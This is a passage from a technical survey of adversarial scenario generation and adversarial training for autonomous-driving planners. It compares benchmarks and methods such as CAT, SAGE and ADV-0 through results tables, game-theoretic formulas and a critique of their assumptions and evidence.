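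In SemanticPlan's collision-prone scenes, only the vehicles respond to the ego. To save computing time, Gu and colleagues generated the pedestrians' paths in advance and replayed them for every planner. As with other replayed traffic, this can add crashes that are not the planner's fault, perhaps more for planners that drive very differently from the ego in the original runs.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that tests like these partly measure PDM-Closed's weaknesses rather than the difficulty of the driving. They say Test14-Hard was filtered for scenes in which PDM-Closed fails. The recorded human drives score 85.96 there, 10.77 points above PDM-Closed but only 5.43 above RAD. RAD closed about half the gap by adding a few manoeuvres, without any better understanding of other drivers.

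A scene that is hard for one planner is often easy for another. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared the scenes that five planners failed on the NAVSIM benchmark. For each pair of planners, both failed only 17% to 44% of the scenes that at least one of them failed. The planners were learned and the traffic did not react to them, so the figures may differ for rule-based planners.

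RAD leads on Test14-Hard because it adds manoeuvres to an already strong planner, not because of the filter. The set was built from PDM-Closed's failures, which should favour every other planner, yet IDM and all the learned planners in the table still score below PDM-Closed there. RAD's designers also developed it on scenes of the same kinds as the test scenes, so its performance on SemanticPlan, which they did not use, would better show whether the repairs work on unfamiliar dangers.

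A test built around one planner's weaknesses is useful for repairing that planner, but it is a poor measure of how far rule-based driving in general lags behind human driving.

### The cost of more rules

A new rule can interfere with existing ones. Hallgarten and colleagues also tested IDM with the lane-choosing rule MOBIL. In InterPlan's lane-change scenes, IDM alone never collided but never reached the required lane. With MOBIL, it reached the lane in 52% of scenes, but its collision-free share fell from 100% to 80%. Some crashes happened because MOBIL relied on cars approaching from behind to brake, and others because the steering controller oscillated during the lane change. The overall InterPlan score stayed at 31.

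More caution can also make a driving system perform worse overall. In another part of SemanticPlan, Gu and colleagues added a language model to an IDM ego to handle lane changes and unusual situations. Allowing the model to order a stop as well reduced the penalty for ignoring the special demands of a scene from 0.561 to 0.146, but progress in those scenes fell from 0.600 to 0.395, and the overall score dropped below that of plain IDM.

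The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of rules, since ten rules form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. RAD's relaxed penalties, for instance, allow it to enter an oncoming lane when its own is blocked. An engineer would need to rerun the blocked-lane scenes that prompted the change and also test the manoeuvre against oncoming cars that speed up. Tuning also takes more computation as rules are added, since trying every combination of five settings with five values each already requires 3,125 versions of the planner.

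An engineer can read the rules of a rule-based system, change one and measure the effect. This is much harder with a learned system. *Challenger* (2025) describes a manual review of crashes by two learned driving systems, UniAD and SparseDrive, which sorted the failures into two types. Either the system mispredicted the adversary's path, or it predicted the path well but still planned a path that collided with it. Neither diagnosis identifies a rule to edit, so the usual remedy is to retrain the network.

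## Training learned driving systems against a changing adversary

A learned ego retrained on a fixed set of crashes may learn to handle those attacks but still fail against others. Closed-loop adversarial training produces new attacks as the ego improves. The ego drives, an attack method searches for paths that cause trouble for the current ego, the ego trains on those paths, and the search starts again.

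### A game between the ego and the adversary

Zhang and colleagues write the training as a game with two players:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\; J(\pi, f), \qquad J(\pi, f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here π is the ego's policy, R is its reward at each step, and f describes how the traffic scene changes from one step to the next. The adversary picks the f that minimizes the ego's total reward J, and the ego is trained to maximize J against that choice. The game is zero-sum because the adversary gains whatever reward the ego loses. A solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own.

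The set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the traffic behaviour that the adversary may use. If it contained every possible behaviour, the adversary could make the ego crash in the first second of every scene, so all policies would score about the same and the ego would have nothing to learn from. In CAT, $\mathcal{F}$ consists of the 32 paths that a motion-forecasting network proposes for one vehicle.

Finding the worst attack for every possible policy would take far too long, so training alternates between the players. CAT repeats these steps:

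1. Pick one of the training scenes at random.
2. Retrieve the ego's last five drives through that scene.
3. Choose the forecast path most likely to hit the ego on those drives.
4. Run the ego against that path and update its network.
5. Store the new drive in place of the oldest.

The forecasting network never changes, so the attacks change only when the recordings do. The recordings lag behind the ego's current policy. With 400 training scenes, the ego completes an average of 400 drives between visits to the same scene, so the oldest of that scene's five recordings is about 2,000 drives old.

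CAT also simplifies the adversary's objective. Zhang and colleagues prove that lowering the ego's reward amounts to finding the most likely adversary path that hits the ego, provided that the ego always heads for its destination and any collision ends the drive. Under those assumptions, only a crash can stop the ego from collecting reward along its route. An ego that stalls breaks the first assumption, and CAT does not search for attacks that cause stalls.

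### Attacks aimed at the learner's own drives

Zhang and colleagues trained TD3 egos from scratch on 400 Waymo scenes and tested them on 100 others. One ego trained on the recorded traffic alone, another against attacks generated by a hand-written rule, and a third against attacks computed against the recorded human drive before training began. The fourth trained with the full CAT loop. Each ego then drove the test scenes twice, once as recorded and once with new CAT attacks aimed at that ego.

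| Attacks in training | Crashes, unmodified scenes | Route completion, unmodified scenes | Crashes, attacked scenes | Route completion, attacked scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.89% | 72.91% | 43.33% | 63.48% |
| Hand-written rule | 15.61% | 62.42% | 30.31% | 56.68% |
| Fixed, aimed at the recorded drive | 17.15% | 68.89% | 36.96% | 63.48% |
| CAT, aimed at the learner's drives | 13.43% | 72.47% | 28.15% | 67.62% |

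In the attacked scenes, training on fixed attacks lowered the crash rate by 6.4 points, and CAT lowered it by another 8.8, more than half of the total gain. CAT's attacks target the learner and change throughout training, while the fixed attacks do neither, so the extra gain could come from either difference or both. Training on attacks computed once against a partly trained ego would have separated the two effects.

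The attacked scenes also favour the CAT-trained ego, because it had practised against the same attack method. The unmodified scenes are a fairer test. There its crash rate was about a third lower than that of the ego trained without attacks, and its route completion was the same within the margin of error. (The route completion of 63.48% appears twice in the published table, with the same error margin, so one of the two entries may be a copying mistake.)

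Part of the gain in unmodified scenes may come from the simulator's use of replayed traffic. An ego trained to dodge attackers should also be good at dodging replayed cars, which never brake for it. Most real drivers would brake, so the skill would prevent fewer crashes on the road than in simulation.

### Egos that become too cautious

The ego trained against the hand-written rule crashed less than the one trained without attacks, but it covered about ten percentage points less of its route in ordinary traffic. Zhang and colleagues call the rule-trained policy over-conservative. Nie and colleagues repeated the comparison, and under attack their rule-trained ego averaged 5.99 m/s, compared with 8.77 m/s for an ego trained on recorded traffic.

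A simple calculation shows how such caution can pay. Suppose that an ego crossing a junction at normal speed covers 60 metres, unless an attacker hits it after 20. A slow ego covers only 40 metres but always escapes. The reward is one point per metre, with one point off for a crash. If the attack would hit the faster ego in a share p of training drives, normal driving earns an average of

$$60(1-p) + (20-1)\,p = 60 - 41p$$

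points, while slow driving earns 40. Slow driving is better once p exceeds 49%. With a crash penalty of ten points, which ADV-0's egos face, the threshold falls to 40%. An attack that nearly always succeeds, used in nearly every training drive, therefore teaches the ego to crawl even where nobody is attacking.

CAT attacks the ego in every training drive, although some attacks miss. Zhang and colleagues found no loss of route completion, but Nie and colleagues found that their CAT-trained ego drove at 6.85 m/s and covered 58% of its route under SAGE's attacks, compared with 62% for the ego trained without attacks. Under CAT's attacks, the two egos' route completion differed by no more than one percentage point. CAT's effect on the ego's caution seems to depend on the training set-up and the test.

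Nie and colleagues designed a curriculum to avoid the problem. It starts with mild, infrequent attacks and raises two settings as training proceeds:

- The intensity of the attacks follows the mixing weight λ between SAGE's realistic and aggressive experts. It rises in a straight line, $\lambda^{(t)} = \lambda_{\text{start}} + (\lambda_{\text{end}} - \lambda_{\text{start}})\,t/T$, over T training steps. The weight on aggression in choosing among the resulting paths rises from 0.5 to 1.
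- The chance that a training drive contains an attack rises from 10% to 90% by the halfway point.

If the chance then stays at 90%, about 70% of training includes an attack. Early in training, the ego meets mostly ordinary traffic while it is still learning to make progress, which keeps p in the calculation above low. Later, the remaining ordinary drives guard against catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while it trains on a new one.

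The egos trained on 300 scenes and drove in 70 others under three kinds of attack. Each cell gives the crash rate, then route completion.

| Attacks in training | Mean speed under SAGE's attacks | Tested on SAGE's attacks | Tested on CAT's attacks | Tested on rule-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.77 m/s | 44% / 62% | 45.4% / 66.5% | 46.1% / 64.2% |
| Hand-written rule | 5.99 m/s | 33% / 50% | 34.8% / 56.9% | 29.3% / 55.6% |
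| CAT | 6.85 m/s | 37% / 58% | 29.8% / 66.0% | 38.9% / 63.3% |
| SAGE with its curriculum | 8.98 m/s | 31% / 69% | 30.7% / 67.8% | 33.4% / 65.5% |

Each ego had the lowest crash rate under the attack it trained on, a sign of overfitting. The CAT-trained ego, for example, crashed in 29.8% of CAT's scenes but in 38.9% of the rule-based ones. Among the attack-trained egos, the SAGE-trained one had the steadiest crash rate, from 30.7% to 33.4%, and was the only one that drove as fast as the ego trained without attacks.

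Many of the gaps in the table are small. In CAT's scenes, SAGE's ego trails CAT's by 0.9 points, less than one scene out of 70. The table also compares whole training methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the curriculum. SAGE's attacks are more realistic than CAT's, which might produce a less timid ego even without a curriculum.

Nie and colleagues also report that SAGE's ego did best overall in unmodified scenes, and they credit the curriculum with limiting forgetting. CAT has no curriculum, but Zhang and colleagues' CAT-trained ego drove better in ordinary scenes than an ego trained only on those scenes, so it showed no forgetting either. These learned egos avoided the trade-off that Rempe and colleagues found with a rule-based planner, which crashed more often in ordinary traffic after they tuned it on attacks.

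### An adversary that learns alongside the ego

As an ego improves, fewer of the 32 paths proposed by a fixed network are difficult for it. Once it survives all of them, further training on that scene adds little. ADV-0, the method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, keeps training the network that proposes the paths. The adversary's objective is to lower the ego's total reward, as in the earlier attack tests.

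For a given ego, the ideal adversary would choose path Y in scene X with probability

$$P^*(Y \mid X) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{prior}}(Y \mid X)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{J(\pi, Y)}{\tau}\right)$$

The traffic prior $P_{\text{prior}}$ favours paths that human drivers often take, and the exponential favours paths that leave the ego with a low reward J. The temperature τ sets the balance between them. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and nobody can compute it because it sums over every possible path. ADV-0 therefore draws a limited number of candidates from its current network and picks candidate k with probability

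$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\hat J_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-\hat J_j/\tau}}$$

where $\hat J_k$ estimates the ego's reward by laying path k over recordings of its recent drives. The prior drops out of this formula because the network already proposes likely paths more often.

The ego learned best at τ = 0.1. With τ near zero, the adversary always played its most damaging attack and probably overwhelmed the ego early in training. At τ = 5, the attacks were too weak to expose the ego's faults consistently. Even at 0.1, the adversary's choice is nearly deterministic. One reward point is roughly one metre of progress, and if the estimates enter the formula unscaled, a path that lowers the ego's estimated reward by one more point is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely to be chosen. The choice is then random only among paths with nearly equal estimates, such as several that meet the ego at the same moment.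 At τ = 5, an extra point makes a path only 1.2 times as likely.

While the ego's policy stays fixed, ADV-0 updates the adversary's network through preferences:

1. The current network proposes paths for a scene.
2. The estimator scores each path against the ego's latest drives.
3. ADV-0 pairs paths that lie more than two metres apart and differ by more than five points in estimated reward. It prefers the path that leaves the ego with less.
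4. The network trains on these pairs with the loss that SAGE uses, which compares its probabilities with those of a frozen copy of the original network.

The frozen copy keeps the attacks close to recorded driving. SAGE forms its pairs once, before the ego's training begins, whereas ADV-0 scores new paths as the ego changes. Reinforcement learning could train the adversary directly toward the same goal, but its gradient estimates are noisy for long paths, and the adversary tends to end up using only one kind of attack.

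The updates made the attacks more dangerous and more varied. The share of attacks with a critically short time to collision rose from 54% to 69%, and the share with rare types of path rose from 14% to 25%. The paths also became less likely to occur in ordinary driving as training progressed.

The researchers then changed how the preferences were scored and compared the resulting egos' average crash rates:

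| How preferences were scored | Ego's crash rate after training |
|---|---|
| Collisions only | 27.0% |
| Collisions and progress | 25.4% |
| ADV-0's estimate of the reward | 24.0% |
| True reward, from simulating each path | 23.7% |

Training against an adversary that looks only for collisions produced a less safe ego, even when safety was measured by the ego's crash rate. Estimating the reward instead of simulating it barely worsened the results. The five-point margin mattered less. Removing it raised the crash rate to 25.5%, and widening it to eight points raised the rate to 24.4%.

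A million training steps took 5.9 hours with ADV-0 on two graphics processors, compared with 4.0 hours with CAT. Training two players against each other can become unstable, but none of ADV-0's five runs of two million steps diverged.

### What ADV-0's theorems assume

One theorem concerns whether the game settles down. It uses a value V(s), the reward that the ego can expect from state s onwards against an adversary that pays a price for straying from the prior:

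$$V(s) = \max_a\left\{-\tau \log \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \text{prior}}\left[\exp\!\left(-\frac{Q(s,a,Y)}{\tau}\right)\right]\right\}$$

Q is the immediate reward for action a plus the discounted value of the state that follows when the adversary drives path Y. The expression in braces lies between the worst case and the average. If two equally likely paths leave the ego with 40 and 10 points, the expression equals 10.7 at τ = 1 and 23.9 at τ = 100, close to the average of 25.

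Each round of updates multiplies the error in V by at most the discount factor γ, so the process converges to a single Nash equilibrium. With γ = 0.99, halving the error can take up to 69 rounds. The theorem covers an idealised game, as the paper acknowledges. The proof requires both players to solve their half of the problem exactly in every round, which no neural network does. It also assumes the adversary can respond to each of the ego's actions, while ADV-0's real adversary commits to one path before the drive starts.

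The other main theorem is about performance on real roads:

$$J(\pi, \text{real}) \;\ge\; J(\pi, \text{adversary}) - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}(G_\psi \,\Vert\, G_{\text{ref}})\right]}$$

$G_\psi$ is the adversary's network, $G_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen original, and KL measures how far $G_\psi$ has moved from $G_{\text{ref}}$. $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward. The formula guarantees that an ego which does well against the adversary will do nearly as well on the road, as long as the adversary has stayed close to the original network.

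The proof assumes that the original network accurately models real traffic. If it does not, the right-hand side needs a further penalty for the difference between the network and real traffic. A network trained on recordings of mostly safe driving is least likely to be accurate for real crashes.

The guarantee is also extremely loose. With γ = 0.99, which Nie and colleagues use for their egos, the penalty is $140\,V_{\max}$ times the square root of the KL term. Total rewards can differ by at most $2V_{\max}$, so the formula guarantees nothing unless KL is below about 0.0002. Changing a 50:50 choice to 51:49 already reaches that limit, and so small a change would hardly be adversarial. A companion theorem bounds the ego's safety violations in the same way, with an even larger multiplier. The theorems explain why ADV-0 limits how far its adversary may drift, but evidence that the training works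 has to come from experiments.

### Attacks that the ego has not met

The main experiment in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* trained egos with six reinforcement-learning algorithms and five random seeds each. Every ego then drove in unmodified scenes and under four kinds of attack. The table gives crash rates averaged over the six algorithms.

| Tested on | ADV-0 | ADV-0 without preference updates | CAT | Hand-written rule | No adversary in training |
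|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified scenes | 15.9% | 16.7% | 18.3% | 20.1% | 20.9% |
| ADV-0's attacks | 28.9% | 31.7% | 33.2% | 33.1% | 37.4% |
| CAT's attacks | 27.1% | 29.9% | 31.3% | 31.1% | 36.8% |
| SAGE's attacks | 26.3% | 27.0% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 33.9% |
| Rule-based attacks | 21.7% | 23.9% | 26.1% | 27.9% | 31.0% |
| Average | 24.0% | 25.8% | 27.9% | 28.7% | 32.0% |
| Average route completion | 71.0% | 68.3% | 67.6% | 65.0% | 64.4% |

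Egos trained with ADV-0 had the lowest crash rate in every comparison, even under attacks that other methods generated. They also completed the largest share of their routes, so caution does not explain their lower crash rates. ADV-0's average crash rate was lower than CAT's with all six algorithms, by 2.6 to 5.5 percentage points. That consistency matters because the rates typically varied by two or three points between seeds.

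TD3 accounts for more than half of the average gain from the preference updates. The updates lowered its average crash rate by 5.9 points, from 31.4% to 25.5%, but lowered the rate for each of the other five algorithms by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. With those five, ADV-0 without the updates already beat CAT by 2.4 to 3.7 points. For most egos, choosing attacks by the whole reward seems to have mattered more than updating the network that proposes them.

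The updates did help against a stronger test adversary that had also learned through preferences. Egos trained without the updates lost 4.9% of their reward, compared with 2.5% for egos trained with them. The gap between performance in training and test scenes also narrowed, which suggests less overfitting.

The cross-tests found less overfitting to particular attacks than Nie and colleagues did. Neither the CAT-trained egos nor the rule-trained egos had the lowest crash rate under the attacks they trained against. The rule-based test looks unusually mild. A hand-written rule crashed an ego trained with PPO, another of the six algorithms, in 69.64% of scenes in the comparison of attack methods. PPO egos trained without an adversary crashed in only 38.1% of the rule-based scenes in the cross-tests, while the figures for CAT's attacks agree closely across the two experiments. If the rule differed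 between them, the last attack row is a weaker test of robustness than its name implies.

### Retraining planners that imitate human drivers

The egos described so far learned by trial and error and output steering and throttle directly. Many learned planners instead imitate recorded drivers and output a path, which a separate controller follows. The ADV-0 experiments also retrained two such planners, PlanTF and SMART. PlanTF predicts several possible paths and scores them, while SMART generates motion piece by piece, much as a language model generates text.

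| Planner | Crash rate before | Crash rate after | Route completion before | Route completion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 35.7% | 26.3% | 62.8% | 67.4% |
| SMART | 39.6% | 30.5% | 58.7% | 63.1% |

These figures are averages over the same five tests. Under attack, the crash rates fell by 9 to 13 points. In unmodified scenes, they fell by 2.1 points for PlanTF and 2.5 for SMART, about as much as the results vary between runs.

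Some of the gain may come from reinforcement learning rather than the adversary, because reinforcement learning lets a planner practise recovering from its own mistakes. Before retraining, both planners had only imitated human driving, and the retraining introduced reinforcement learning and attacks together. The published comparison includes no planner retrained with reinforcement learning in ordinary traffic.

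Both planners still crashed more often than the average ADV-0 ego in the cross-tests. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* suggests two reasons. A planner trained by imitation copes badly when an attack pushes it into a situation missing from the human driving it learned from, and it reacts late because it follows each plan for a while before replanning.

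The paper also attributes the improved safety partly to slower driving, since the retrained planners scored worse on a term that penalises any departure from 10 m/s. But the two-second plans they chose covered 14 to 16% more ground than before, which slower driving would not produce unless collisions had cut the earlier plans short.

### Dangerous scenes from real recordings

An ego that handles synthetic attacks may still fail in dangerous situations that occur naturally. To check this, the ADV-0 team searched held-out Waymo recordings for scenes with a time to collision below 0.4 seconds, hard braking, abrupt changes in acceleration or rare types of path. They also included scenes where one road user reached a spot within a second of another leaving it.

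The egos drove these scenes in simulation, once with the other vehicles replaying their recorded paths and once with IDM and MOBIL controlling those vehicles. The table reports the shortest time to collision in each scene, averaged over scenes. A near miss is a dangerously close approach without a collision.

| Attacks in training | Time to collision, replayed traffic | Time to collision, reacting traffic | Near misses, replayed traffic | Near misses, reacting traffic |
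|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 s | 0.59 s | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Hand-written rule | 1.60 s | 0.86 s | 68.8% | 74.5% |
| CAT | 1.42 s | 0.83 s | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| ADV-0 | 1.53 s | 0.99 s | 61.0% | 63.5% |

All three kinds of adversarial training increased the ego's time margin. ADV-0's ego had the fewest near misses in both kinds of traffic and drove most smoothly, with average jerk about 40% below that of the ego trained without attacks.

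ADV-0 had the longest time to collision only in reacting traffic, although the paper reports that it had the highest safety margins. In replayed traffic, the rule-trained ego's time to collision was slightly longer, but the difference is well within the spread of the results. Slow driving can also produce a long time to collision. An ego 10 metres behind a stopped car has two seconds at 5 m/s but only one at 10 m/s.

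The published measures for these scenes do not include crash rates or route completion. This makes the near-miss rate hard to interpret, because a drive that ends in a collision no longer counts as a near miss, so an ego that turned near misses into crashes would seem to improve. ADV-0's lower crash rates in the other tests make this unlikely to explain its whole lead, but crash counts for these scenes would have settled the question.

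### Evidence from real cars

The CAT, SAGE and ADV-0 results all come from the MetaDrive simulator. Zhang and colleagues consider their results promising for real driving because the test scenes come from real recordings. Those recordings supply realistic roads and starting positions, but the ego's sensors, its tyres and the attacker's behaviour are still simulated. A policy that outputs steering and throttle learns how MetaDrive's car responds to them, and a real car will respond somewhat differently.

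Zhang and colleagues note that only vehicles attack during training, so the ego never encounters a hostile or careless pedestrian or cyclist. ADV-0's egos also do not drive from camera images, and extending the method to egos that do may require a differentiable renderer that produces realistic scenes.

Demonstrating a benefit on public roads would take a lot of driving. Suppose a fleet has injury crashes at Waymo's benchmark rate for human drivers, 3.77 per million miles, and retraining cuts them by a third, as CAT did for crashes in unmodified scenes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level, the fleet would have to drive about 31 million miles with the old software and another 31 million with the new.

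Tests on a track would need far less driving, because every run can contain an attack. If the crash rates under attack were the 43% and 28% that Zhang and colleagues measured, about 150 runs with each version of the policy would have the same chance of showing the difference. Feng and colleagues made 156 and 117 runs in their two track tests, which estimated a real car's crash rate among virtual vehicles but did not retrain its software. The same set-up could compare a policy before and after adversarial training. The simulator would convert the virtual cars' positions into the laser readings that the policy expects. This would test the policy with a real car's steering and brakes, but not with real sensor data.
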